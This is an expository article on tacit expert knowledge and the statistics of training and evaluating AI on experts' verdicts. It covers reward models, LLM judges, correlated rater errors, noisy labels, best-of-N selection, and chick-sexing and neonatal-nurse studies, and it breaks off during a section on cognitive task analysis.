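# Overseeing AI on tasks where experts cannot say how they judge

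## Skilled judgment without stated criteria, and how AI is trained on it

Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could pick out infants developing life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. When researchers asked how, the nurses at first could not say. The psychologists Kahneman and Klein recount the case in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), a paper on when expert intuition deserves trust.

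The nurses had what is usually called tacit knowledge, which a person uses in judging or acting but cannot fully put into words. People acquire it wherever they learn a skill by practice, from medical diagnosis to chick sexing (sorting day-old chicks by sex). AI developers rely on it when they train and test AI systems on experts' verdicts. A verdict is an overall judgment of a case or of a system's output (a label, a score or a choice between two), given without reasons. A system trained on verdicts can acquire skills that nobody knows how to write down as rules. It can also acquire the experts' mistakes, or learn to track some feature that the experts never looked at, and without stated reasons it is hard to tell which has happened.

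### Tacit knowledge and its kinds

The term comes from Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-British chemist and philosopher. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, started from the remark that we know some things we cannot tell. His best-known version, "we can know more than we can tell", dates from 1966. His first example is a cyclist, who may have no idea how he keeps his balance, or an entirely wrong idea, and still ride perfectly well. So an expert can explain a skill incorrectly and still perform it well.

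Polanyi explained this in terms of attention. Someone who recognises a face attends to the whole face and relies on the details of eyes, lips and chin without focusing on them. Nobody can rely on a detail like this and study it at the same time; a batsman who looks at his bat instead of the ball misplays the stroke. Polanyi thought the same was true of a doctor recognising a disease or a taxonomist identifying an insect, and that this is why textbook lists of symptoms are useless to medical students until they have practised at the bedside. He also cited laboratory experiments. In one, people saw nonsense syllables, some of which were always followed by an electric shock. They came to expect the shock at the right syllables, but when asked to identify those syllables, they named the wrong ones.

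Polanyi accepted that a person can later turn to the details of their tacit knowledge and make some of them explicit, but never all. This worked rather well with the nurses. The researchers took them back through specific past incidents and drew out a range of cues, some of them new to the nursing and medical literature and a few opposite to the signs of infection in adults. One of the researchers and another colleague later confirmed the findings with nurses from a second hospital and used them to build a training programme.

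How much an interview can recover depends on why the knowledge was unspoken. The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, distinguishes three kinds:

- *Relational* tacit knowledge is unspoken for no deep reason. The expert is keeping a secret, or it does not occur to her that the listener needs to be told.
- *Somatic* tacit knowledge sits in the body, like balance on a bicycle. Science could in principle spell it out, even if the cyclist cannot.
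- *Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a community. Machines can take over much of a master baker's work, but how far a loaf may deviate and still pass is something that only people who share the practice can judge. Collins sees no way, as far as anyone can foresee, to make this kind explicit.

Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge usually occur together and feel alike to the person who has them, but they call for different remedies. Better questions will bring out relational knowledge, and measurement may bring out somatic knowledge. If Collins is right about collective knowledge, the verdicts of the community's members are the best record of it a developer can get. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) uses his scheme in a computational study of preferences. The study is a step towards measuring the articulability gap, which is the part of a shared judgment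 that a model trained on the verdicts predicts and a model given only written criteria does not.

### From verdict to training signal

The simplest way to train AI on expert judgment is to use labels. An expert assigns each case to a class, such as "abnormal" or "normal" for a mammogram, without having to explain the decision. A classifier, a model that sorts cases into classes, assigns a probability to each class. The training penalty for each case is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the expert's label. For a mammogram the radiologist labelled "abnormal", the penalty is 0.36 if the model gave that label a probability of 0.7, and 1.61 if it gave 0.2. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the total penalty.

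Even a radiologist's first impression can serve as a training label. In *Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer before any overt signs*, Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018) tested 23 radiologists on the sense of abnormality they get from a momentary glimpse of a mammogram. *Computer-extracted global radiomic features can predict the radiologists' first impression* reports that numerical measurements of the whole image predict that impression. Radiologists can partly express it, however. In *Finding cancer in mammograms*, radiologists who saw an image for a quarter of a second could also point to the location of the abnormality more often than chance.

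Labels suit cases that fall into classes. For a letter, a summary or a piece of advice, developers more often ask for a preference comparison, a verdict on which of two outputs is better. This is the basis of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that became widely known through ChatGPT. According to Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, it arose as a way to handle goals that are hard to specify, because people often cannot express what they prefer. The comparisons go into a reward model, typically a language model with an added final layer that gives each output a single number, r. The Bradley-Terry formula links these numbers to the expert's choices:

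P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the two outputs have equal rewards, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. If A's reward is higher by 1, it predicts that the expert will choose A about 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 3, about 95%. The reward model is trained like a classifier. With a gap of 1 in A's favour, the penalty is 0.31 if the expert chose A and 1.31 if she chose B. Each adjustment raises the reward of the chosen output relative to the other. Developers then have a second model write answers, use the reward model in place of the expert to score them, and train the second model towards higher scores.

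Only the difference between rewards enters the formula, so adding the same amount to both changes nothing. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. It cautions that using the formula does not imply that human values are a single number. It explains that the reward represents whatever the judge went by on the sampled cases, and that the data do not fully determine it beyond those cases. Comparisons are easy to give but convey little information. As *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) points out, an annotator may weigh correctness, safety, politeness and clarity against one another, but the model receives only the resulting choice.

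A rubric is a written list of criteria for judging an output, often with weights. An LLM judge, a large language model that scores outputs, checks an answer against each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria the answer meets. An answer that meets criteria weighted 5 and 3 but misses one weighted 2 earns 0.8. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a training run with 402 prompts and an average of 7.4 expert-curated yes/no criteria per prompt. The average score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the training data to 0.825 in the third, then declined. Judging for the whole run cost about $12, which helps explain the method's appeal.

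Of these routes, only the rubric needs stated criteria, and those do not have to come from an expert. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) lists methods that extract rubrics from preference comparisons and others that generate them from the outputs of the model in training. Scoring with a rubric still involves judgment. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model under five different LLM judges and found a substantial spread in the resulting scores. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) notes that an LLM judge without a rubric typically works from implicit criteria, which leaves them as unstated as the expert's.

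The criteria experts write down may not be the ones they use. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, adapted a language model to imitate each of nine experts who had scored business proposals. For seven of the nine, adding the expert's written criteria to a description of their background reduced the share of the model's scores that exactly matched the expert's, by between 0.8 and 13.3 percentage points. The model was small, the researchers tried the criteria with only one editing technique, and the experts wrote the criteria after scoring the proposals, so some may be rationalisations. The result fits Polanyi's example of the cyclist, but it cannot show whether the experts misdescribed their judgment or the technique made poor use of a good description.

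### Agreement, correctness and reasons

Three properties of expert judgment are easy to confuse, but a judgment can lack any one of them and still have the other two. Reliability is how much verdicts on the same case agree, whether they come from different experts or from one expert judging it repeatedly. Validity is how well verdicts match what they are meant to track. Articulability is whether experts can say what their verdicts are based on.

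Suppose three appraisers value a house at $280,000, $300,000 and $320,000, and it sells for $300,000. Each can clearly explain their estimate and the average is exactly right, but their reliability is poor. Any one estimate may be far off, since estimates that differ cannot all be right. Kahneman and Klein note that even a single judge often reaches different conclusions when shown the same case information on separate occasions.

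As a young assessor of officer candidates in the Israeli army, Kahneman watched the candidates in field tests, interviewed them and felt sure he could predict how they would do. Statistics from the officer training school showed that the validity of the assessments was negligible. Assessors can also agree every time, and state their rule easily, without their verdicts having any validity. This would happen if two assessors both favoured whichever candidate took charge first, and taking charge had nothing to do with later performance.

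When people recognize familiar faces, only articulability is missing. A man's friends agree on who he is, and they are right, but Polanyi observed that any description they can give would fit millions of other people. A rarer case is Joy Milne, who noticed a change in her husband's scent before doctors diagnosed him with Parkinson's disease. *Detection of Volatile Organic Compounds as an emerging strategy for Parkinson’s disease* describes a blind pilot test in which she sorted T-shirts worn by patients and by healthy controls. She misplaced only one, from a control who received a Parkinson's diagnosis soon afterwards. That diagnosis was an outcome check, which is a later fact, independent of the expert, that shows whether a verdict was right. Chemists have since begun to describe the smell explicitly. *Classification of Parkinson’s disease and isolated REM sleep behaviour disorder* found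 55 chemical features of skin oil whose levels in people with a sleep disorder that can precede Parkinson's were between those of patients and controls.

Researchers usually report reliability as a coefficient. For verdicts that fall into classes the common one is Cohen's kappa, which corrects the raw rate of agreement for the agreement that chance would produce. Take two readers who sort the same 100 mammograms:

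| | Second reader: abnormal | Second reader: normal |
|---|---|---|
| **First reader: abnormal** | 5 | 5 |
| **First reader: normal** | 5 | 85 |

The two readers agree on 90 of the 100 images. Each calls only 10 images abnormal, so if they assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would still agree on about 82. Kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance: (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. If each reader had called half the images abnormal, the same 90 agreements would give a kappa of 0.80, so kappa depends on how common the classes are as well as on the readers.

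For numerical scores, the counterpart is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between cases. Suppose one expert gives three essays 3, 5 and 7 points and a more generous colleague gives them 5, 7 and 9. The essays' average scores (4, 6 and 8) have a variance of 4, the experts' averages (5 and 7) have a variance of 2, and there is no other variation. The ICC for absolute agreement is therefore 4 / (4 + 2) = 0.67. The ICC for consistency ignores the difference in generosity, and it is 1 here because the experts' scores differ by the same 2 points on every essay. It therefore matters which version a study reports, and whether the AI is trained on scores or on preference comparisons. The colleague's two extra points would remain in the scores but disappear from the comparisons, because both experts would make the same choice on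 every pair. Neither coefficient measures validity, since two experts who share a mistake can still reach a perfect 1.

### What oversight loses without criteria

When an expert gives reasons for a verdict, a supervisor can object that a criterion is irrelevant or that the expert misapplied it. Without reasons, she can only accept the verdict, ask another expert or wait for an outcome to check it against, which for many tasks never comes. Anyone who later reviews a model trained on such verdicts has the same limited options.

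The model can learn a feature that only coincided with what the expert saw. Reward models often favour longer answers even when these are no more helpful, according to research reviewed in *Selective Tie Learning* (2026). Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) produced the same kind of error under controlled conditions in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*. A simulated robot had to pick up the larger of two cubes, which was always red during training. The reward model predicted 98% of preferences correctly on new pairs of the same kind, but only 54%, close to chance, when the researchers swapped the colours. A version that worked from camera images fell from 83% to 17%, which means that it mostly preferred the wrong cube. The reward model learned largely the wrong thing even though every verdict it was trained on was consistent and correct, having been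 generated by a program that always favoured the larger cube.

Hwang and colleagues found that adding reasons to the comparisons helped. They attached the sentence "the cube is larger" to the comparisons and trained the reward model to explain each preference by the features that matched the sentence. In a setting with two tasks, accuracy after the colour swap reached 82%, compared with 60% for a model that learned the same tasks without reasons. Accuracy was still 78% when only a quarter of the comparisons carried a reason, whereas giving more comparisons to models trained without reasons barely improved them. But the reasons in this experiment were true by construction, and the researchers acknowledge that their method is limited by its dependence on reliable reasons. The nurses could not give reasons at first, and the people in the syllable experiment gave wrong ones.

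## What statistics says about learning from imperfect verdicts

A developer who cannot examine an expert's reasons can still collect more verdicts, by asking several experts about each case or by having experts judge more cases. Averaging independent verdicts reduces random error, which varies from verdict to verdict, as when a tired radiologist misreads an image she would usually get right. It does not remove systematic error, which recurs in the same direction on the same kind of case.

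### Majority votes and shared blind spots

Three experts are sorting mammograms into abnormal and normal. Each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, meaning that one expert's mistake on an image does not make the others more likely to get it wrong. All three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) states the general rule, which goes back to Condorcet in 1785: if voters are independent and each does better than chance, the majority's accuracy rises with the number of voters and approaches 100%.

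Now suppose that 10% of the images show a kind of tumour that none of the experts ever learned to recognise, so they all get these images wrong. Each expert can still be right 80% of the time overall by being right on 88.9% of the other images. If their mistakes on those other images are independent, the majority does as follows:

| Number of experts | Majority right, independent mistakes | Majority right, shared blind spot |
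|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 86.9% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 89.9% |
| No limit | 100% | 90% |

Adding more experts cannot raise the vote's accuracy above 90%, because they all give the same wrong answer on the remaining tenth of the images. Unanimous agreement is also much weaker evidence than it seems. When nine experts with the blind spot all agree, they are wrong 24% of the time, compared with about four times in a million for nine experts whose mistakes are independent.

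Statisticians measure this overlap by the correlation between experts' errors, ρ, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 if the experts always err on the same cases. The effective number of independent experts in a panel of k is

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

In the blind-spot example, ρ is 0.44, so nine experts are worth 2.0 independent ones, and even an unlimited panel is worth only 1/ρ = 2.25.

Real panels can be about this bad. Kohli asked nine large language models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine worth 2.18 independent judges. The majority was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, only slightly more than the best single judge's 71.8%. If the judges had erred independently, the majority would have been right on about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with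 fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Kohli estimates that ten people labelling such items are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones. But the study took the majority label of 100 human annotators as the right answer, so any mistake that most people make would have counted as correct.

Experts' errors become correlated when they learn from the same textbooks, look at the same misleading scan or discuss a case before judging it. Recruiting judges with different backgrounds is an obvious remedy, but choosing AI judges from different developers is not enough to make their errors independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI on pairs of answers, one of which was known to be better. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred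 together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The correlation hardly changed when Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, as measured by weaker models' errors, so it does not seem to arise merely because accurate judges get only the hardest cases wrong. The experiment does not identify the cause.

Adding five weaker models to a panel of six leading ones made the judges' errors more independent. The panel's effective size doubled from 1.9 to 3.8, and the majority's accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three models from different developers were still more accurate on their own, at 93.3%, so a panel's effective size is a poor guide to its accuracy.

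### How reliable an average is

When experts give numerical scores, the usual starting point is to treat each score as the sum of a true score and a random error. Let r be the reliability of a single rater, measured by the intraclass correlation. If errors are independent, averaging k raters leaves the variation in true scores as it was and divides the error variance by k. The reliability of the average is then

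kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The Spearman-Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published independently in 1910, gives the reliability of the average of several raters from the reliability of one. If a single rater has a reliability of 0.30, the average of three raters has 0.90 / 1.60 = 0.56 and the average of ten has 3.0 / 3.7 = 0.81. Reaching 0.90 takes 21 raters. Studies of agreement show how reliability varies between fields.

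Reliability also limits how well an AI model can appear to do when tested against one expert. Even a model that predicted the true scores perfectly would correlate with that expert's scores at only √r, which is 0.55 when r is 0.30, because the expert's random errors are unpredictable. The same model would reach 0.75 against the average of three experts and 0.90 against the average of ten. Dividing an observed correlation by this limit corrects for the expert's errors, so a model that correlates at 0.45 with one expert would correlate at about 0.82 with the true scores. It would also match the expert better than a second expert does, since two experts correlate at only 0.30. A model trained on the same expert's verdicts can exceed the limit, because it can learn her habits, which the formula treats as error.

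The "true score" in this calculation is the average that an unlimited number of similar raters would give, so it includes any bias they share. The formula for the effective number of experts has the same form, but it uses the correlation between the experts' errors, and a high correlation lowers the effective number. Calculating that correlation requires cases with known answers.

### Estimating error rates without known answers

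A simple majority vote gives a careless rater as much weight as a careful one. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate each rater's error rates from the verdicts alone. Dawid and Skene developed the method for patient records, where the true answer is often unavailable.

Their method assumes that each case has one true class, which nobody observes. Each rater has a confusion matrix, a table with the probability of each answer for each true class. A radiologist's table might show that she calls 90% of abnormal images abnormal and 20% of normal ones abnormal. The key assumption, as *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) points out, is that raters' answers are independent once the true class is fixed. The estimation is a loop, which *DAiSEE* (2016) used to label video clips for boredom, confusion,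 engagement and frustration:

1. Guess the class of each case, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and calculate each rater's error rates.
3. Use the error rates to recalculate the probability of each class for each case.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures settle.

In step 3, the probability of a class is proportional to how common the class is, multiplied by each rater's probability of giving the answer they gave if that class were correct.

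An example shows how this can work without an answer key. Anna is right 90% of the time, Ben and Carl are each right 60% of the time, normal and abnormal images are equally common, and all mistakes are independent. A majority vote is right 79% of the time, which is worse than Anna alone. But Anna agrees with each of the others on 58% of cases, while Ben and Carl agree with each other on only 52%. Only one set of better-than-chance accuracies (90%, 60% and 60%) fits these agreement rates, and the loop finds it given enough cases. If Anna then calls an image abnormal and the others call it normal, the odds that it is abnormal are (0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.6)² = 4 to 1. Anna's verdict therefore outweighs the other two, and the combined verdicts are right 90% of the time.

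Suppose Ben and Carl instead learn from the same flawed manual and always make the same mistakes. Each is still right 60% of the time, and Anna still agrees with each of them on 58% of cases, but Ben and Carl now agree on every case. The loop assumes that raters err independently, and two independent raters who always agreed in this way would have to be always right. It therefore estimates Ben and Carl's accuracy at 100% and Anna's at 58%, and settles on Ben and Carl's shared verdicts, which are wrong 40% of the time. More cases make these estimates more precise but do not correct them.

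*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends the Dawid-Skene method over majority voting when annotators have different error patterns. Kohli's results with nine AI judges show that it may add little when judges share errors. On the 1,000 items where the majority was right 72.0% of the time, Dawid-Skene was right 70.7% of the time. Even weighting the judges by their accuracy on items with known answers raised the majority's 72.0% only to 72.2%. On another dataset, Dawid-Skene was right 89.5% of the time and the majority 88.7%.

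Medical statisticians have the same problem when they compare diagnostic tests for a disease that no test detects with certainty. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* explains that tests may err together because they measure the same substance in the body, or because they all work less well in mild cases. Ignoring these shared errors biases estimates of the tests' accuracy. Statisticians can account for shared errors in their models, but they need to know which tests tend to err together. *Latent Class Log-Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual models of this kind as difficult to implement.

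### Training on noisy labels

Errors can also cancel across cases. A model that learns from thousands of mammograms, each with one radiologist's label, in effect averages the labels of similar images. The simplest theory assumes that every label has the same chance f of being flipped, whatever the image and whatever its true class. If p is the true probability that a certain kind of image is abnormal, then

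P(label is "abnormal") = f + (1 − 2f)p

With f = 0.3, a true probability of 0.9 becomes 0.66 and a true probability of 0.4 becomes 0.46. Both stay on the same side of one half, as every p does when f is below 0.5. So the classifier that makes the fewest errors on the flipped labels also makes the fewest errors on the true ones. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013) derive this as a special case of a more general result in *Learning with Noisy Labels*.

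Learning from flipped verdicts takes more data, because the flips pull every probability towards one half. Natarajan and colleagues prove an error bound whose main term grows in proportion to 1 / (1 − 2f). Such terms usually shrink with the square root of the number of cases, so holding the bound steady takes about 1 / (1 − 2f)² times as many cases. That is 2.8 times as many at 20% noise and 25 times at 40%. In one of their experiments, on artificial data, classifiers that corrected for the noise were still right more than 88% of the time when 40% of the labels were wrong.

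A model can become more accurate than the experts who trained it. If radiologists err at random on 20% of images, a model trained on enough of their labels can learn the underlying rule without learning the errors. Psychologists study a similar effect with the lens model, which separates what a judge knows from how consistently she applies it.

The same reasoning applies to careless preference comparisons. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) assume that an annotator judges some pairs carefully and chooses at random on the rest. Suppose she chooses at random 40% of the time. If a careful annotator would choose answer A 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1 in the Bradley-Terry formula, she chooses it 64% of the time. A reward model trained on her choices still ranks A first, but it learns a gap of only 0.57. A gap of 3 shrinks to 1.2. Liu and colleagues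 also warn that such comparisons typically have no true label, because annotators may legitimately prefer different answers. Careless verdicts then obscure the population's preference rather than a fact about the answers.

#### When one kind of mistake is more common

Experts may miss abnormal images more often than they raise false alarms. If they miss 40% of abnormal images and never call a normal one abnormal, the formula of Natarajan and colleagues shows that a model trained to match them will call an image abnormal only when the true probability of abnormality exceeds 83%. A developer who knows these error rates can easily correct the problem by having the model call an image abnormal whenever it predicts at least a 30% chance that an expert would.

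The correction may be impossible when the error rates are unknown. *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023) proves that the labels alone determine the best classifier only when there are two equally common classes. Further assumptions can help. For example, Im and Grigas (2023) note in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* that some methods estimate the rates from "anchor points", cases that certainly belong to one class.

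#### When errors depend on the case

Experts usually make more mistakes on some cases than on others. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives the example of a blurry X-ray, which is easier to mislabel than a clear one. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, prove that these uneven errors do not change which classifier is best if the error rate is below 50% on every case and, for each case, does not depend on which class is correct. A model's excess error is the amount by which its error rate exceeds the best classifier's. It may be larger when measured against the truth than against the labels, but at most 1 / (1 − 2f) times as large, where f is now the error rate on the hardest case. If f is 40%, the factor is five.

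But this guarantee covers only the plain error rate, in which missing a cancer counts the same as a false alarm. A hospital might instead want to recall every patient with more than a 10% chance of cancer. If experts mislabel 5% of clear images and 30% of blurry ones, Menon and colleagues' formulas imply that the hospital should recall patients when the predicted chance of an "abnormal" label exceeds 14% for clear images and 34% for blurry ones. To set these cutoffs, the hospital would need to know how often the experts err on each kind of image.

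On a shared blind spot, more than half the labels are wrong, so a model that learns the labels well learns the mistake. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, calculate how much error is unavoidable. Suppose the labels for a share ε of cases point to the wrong class or carry too little information about the right one. With two classes, no learning method can guarantee an excess error below ε/2, however many labels it has. For a 10% blind spot, that limit is 5%. To reach it, a method would have to know where the blind spot lies and guess at random there. Ordinary training, which ignores the noise, guarantees an excess error of at most ε plus a term that shrinks as data grows, and Zhu and colleagues show that this guarantee is nearly the best possible.

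Im and Grigas similarly conclude that if errors may depend on both the case and its true class, learning from noisy labels requires either strong assumptions or some correctly labeled cases. Outcome checks are one source of correct labels.

A model can avoid its teachers' shared mistakes if it cannot tell which cases prompt them. Suppose misleading referral letters cause every radiologist to misread some patients' images, and the model sees only the images. If nothing in the images reveals which patients had such a letter, the model cannot single them out. Their wrong labels then act like random errors among the labels of similar images, and the more numerous correct labels outweigh them. The model learns a shared mistake when it can recognise the cases in which its teachers make it.

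### Choosing the best output

When a model predicts verdicts, each kind of case matters in proportion to how often it occurs. But if a developer uses the model's scores to choose between outputs, the highest-scoring outputs matter far more than the rest.

Suppose that 1% of the answers a model writes are bad but get higher scores from experts than any good answer, perhaps because they contain a persuasive false argument. The experts rank all other answers correctly. Given a random pair of answers, they prefer the better one about 98% of the time, which would look excellent in a test of their judgment. But a developer who generates 100 answers and keeps the one with the highest score will get a bad answer if any of the 100 is bad, which has a probability of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The probability is about 10% for the best of 10 answers and 99% for the best of 500.

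*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves that the same expression limits the harm in general. If a reward model is wrong only on the highest-scoring share δ of outputs, the loss from choosing the highest-scoring of N outputs is at most 1 − (1 − δ)^N times the difference between the best and the worst possible output. The defect has little effect until N approaches 1/δ, so a test with small N can easily miss it.

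Reinforcement learning shifts probability towards high scores in a similar way. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives the formula for the common version, which penalises moving away from the original model. Training multiplies the original probability of each output by exp(reward / λ), where a smaller λ means a weaker penalty, and then rescales the products to sum to 1. With λ = 0.2, if the bad 1% of answers get a reward of 1 and all others get 0, the bad answers' share rises to 60%.

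Many errors in a score do no such harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a constant error leaves the choice unchanged. Gui and colleagues show that if random errors are independent of quality and normally distributed, a larger N never makes the chosen output worse on average. If extreme errors are more common than under a normal distribution, a very high score may indicate little except a large error as N grows, and the chosen output is then no better than average. If the errors are largest for the worst outputs, choosing the highest score can be worse than choosing at random.

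In practice, such failures seem uncommon at modest values of N. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of a reward model and a task, with 32 answers to each prompt. The answers scoring in the top eighth were worse than average in only six combinations, all involving writing code. In one of these, choosing the highest-scoring of 32 programs lowered the share of correct ones by 17 percentage points. Still, tests of this size cannot rule out rarer defects. If 0.1% of answers were bad but always scored highest, a bad answer would be chosen 3% of the time from 32 answers and 63% of the time from 1,000. The tasks also had checkable answers, and nobody could have found the failures without them.

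### Which errors more verdicts can cure

In this table, "more experts" means several independent verdicts on each case, and "more data" means more cases with one verdict each from the same source.

| Type of error | Do more experts cure it? | Does more data cure it? | What else helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random slips, equally likely on every case | Yes | Yes | |
| More slips on hard cases, below 50% on each and equal for both classes | Yes | Yes for the plain error rate, but not for other cutoffs | Error rates for each kind of case |
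| One expert's personal bias | Yes, if other experts' biases differ | No | Cases with known answers |
| Independent slips below 50%, but more common for one class | Yes | No | Known error rates |
| Blind spot shared by all experts | No | No | Outcome checks |
| Rare bad outputs that score highest with all experts | No | No | Choosing among fewer outputs, and outcome checks on those with the highest scores |

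## Experiments on putting experts' criteria into words

An expert who cannot state her criteria may be using criteria that somebody else could state. Researchers can test this by working out a criterion with the expert's help and teaching it to novices. If the novices then give the same verdicts as the expert, the criterion captures at least part of how she judges.

### Chick sexing

Egg producers want to remove male chicks before paying to feed them, but visible differences such as the rooster's comb appear only after about a month. Professional sexers can sort about 1,000 day-old chicks an hour by their genitals, with over 98% accuracy. Horsey's *The art of chicken sexing* reports that sexers say they have no idea how they decide in many cases. One sexer said of a chick, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel".

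Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, tried to find out what chick sexers were seeing. Biederman, a psychologist who studies vision, had puzzled on and off for almost two decades over a published set of 18 pictures of chick genitals, nine male and nine female, without finding a difference. He and Shiffrar went to Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years. They watched him work, interviewed him and asked him to circle the critical area in each picture. He circled the "bead", a bump about the size of a pinhead. When they compared the beads, they noticed that the male ones were convex and the female ones flat or concave. They showed Carlson a sketch of the difference, and he agreed with it.

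Some sexers already put this contrast into words, describing males as "round" and females as "pointy". But none of the five professionals Biederman and Shiffrar interviewed next remembered seeing a simple diagram of it in training. They had learned by sexing live chicks while experts checked the results.

To test the rule, Biederman and Shiffrar showed the 18 pictures to 36 students and academics who had never sexed a chick. One group then spent about a minute reading a sheet that explained where to find the bead and which shapes to look for. When they judged the pictures again in a different order, their accuracy rose from 60.5% to 84%. A control group of 16 people, who repeated the task without the sheet, went from 59.0% to 54.1%, so practice does not explain the gain. The two groups came from different universities and were not randomly assigned, but they started at about the same accuracy.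 The five professionals scored 72% on the same pictures.

The novices also came to make the same mistakes as the professionals. Biederman and Shiffrar calculated how often each group judged each picture correctly and correlated the results across pictures. The correlation between novices and professionals rose from 0.21 before the instruction to 0.82 after it, which is close to the maximum. When the researchers split the professionals at random into two groups, the groups correlated at 0.57. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of all five then has a reliability of 0.73, so even a perfect model of the professionals' shared judgment would correlate with that average at only about 0.85. These figures are rough because there were only five professionals and 18 pictures, but the shared mistakes are good evidence that the professionals relied on the same contour as the instructed novices.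 All five professionals mistook one female for a male in a picture whose angle made her concave bead look convex.

Still, the novices beat the professionals only at sexing chicks from photographs, which professionals never do. The pictures came from articles meant to illustrate rare and difficult types. Weighting each type by how often it occurs among real chicks raises the professionals' score to 84.1% and the instructed novices' to 89.8%. Biederman and Shiffrar guess that the professionals still score below their accuracy at work because photographs hide the contour. With a live chick, a sexer can press on the bead and watch its shape change, but this takes a deft and sensitive hand, which the novices had not trained.

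The rule also leaves out most of what the professionals spent years learning. They estimated that they had needed 2.4 months to reach 95% accuracy, but an average of 3.3 years, at about a million chicks a year, to reach their best level. They spent much of the extra time learning rare "types", of which one sexer counted 45 for each sex. Learning these types affected a sexer's pay. In the 1960s, one hatchery paid sexers 1 cent for each correct chick and charged them 35 cents for each mistake, so they broke even at 97.2% accuracy. A sexer who was right 95% of the time would have lost 0.8 cents per chick, while one at 99.4%, the professionals' average best, would have earned almost 0.8 cents. Biederman and Shiffrar suggest that an album of rare types could speed up this learning, but did not try it.

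Horsey argues that many skills which seem to work by overall impression actually depend on separate cues. Fluent readers, for example, feel that they recognise whole words at a glance. But when experimenters asked people whether a word named a flower and showed them "rows", many said yes, so they must have been turning the letters into sounds without noticing. Bird-watchers, similarly, can often identify a bird from its overall look, which they call its "jizz". Horsey describes a crowd that gathered to see a distant wader with a jizz nobody recognised. When it landed nearby, it proved to be a very common species that had lost its tail, so the tail had evidently been part of what the bird-watchers relied on.

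If Horsey is right, experts' criteria can be hard to state only because the experts no longer notice them, or never did. During the Second World War, expert aircraft spotters in Britain could not explain how they had learned their skill or how to teach it, so instructors had to develop training partly by trial and error. Today's instructors point out specific features that distinguish one aircraft from another.

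### Interviews about particular cases

Unlike chick sexers, who can point at a picture, many experts judge situations that unfold over hours. Researchers study such judgments with cognitive task analysis, a family of interview methods for finding the cues and strategies behind skilled judgment. Its best-known success is Crandall and Getchell-Reiter's 1993 study of the neonatal nurses. Kahneman and Klein say the method does not depend on experts explaining themselves correctly, because researchers infer how the judgment works from what experts tell them about specific incidents.

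Militello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, describes such interviews in detail. Her subject was necrotizing enterocolitis, a bowel disease of premature babies that kills 20–40% of those who get it. Its early signs, such as a growing belly or traces of blood in the stool, are easy to mistake for an immature digestive system. Militello's team interviewed 19 nurses from three hospitals for one and a half to two hours each. A typical interview went as follows:

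1. The nurse recalled a baby she had correctly suspected of having the disease.
2. The interviewer and the nurse drew up a timeline of the case.
3. They went through the timeline, and the nurse described what she had noticed, thought and suspected at each point.
4. They moved on to a case in which the nurse's suspicion had been wrong, and one in which she had missed the early signs.

The analysts then divided the incidents into 117 stages, starting a new stage wherever the nurse's assessment had changed. They recorded the cues and the nurse's level of concern at each stage. Two of the analysts independently coded a sample of 24 stages and agreed well on the cues, with a kappa of 0.81.

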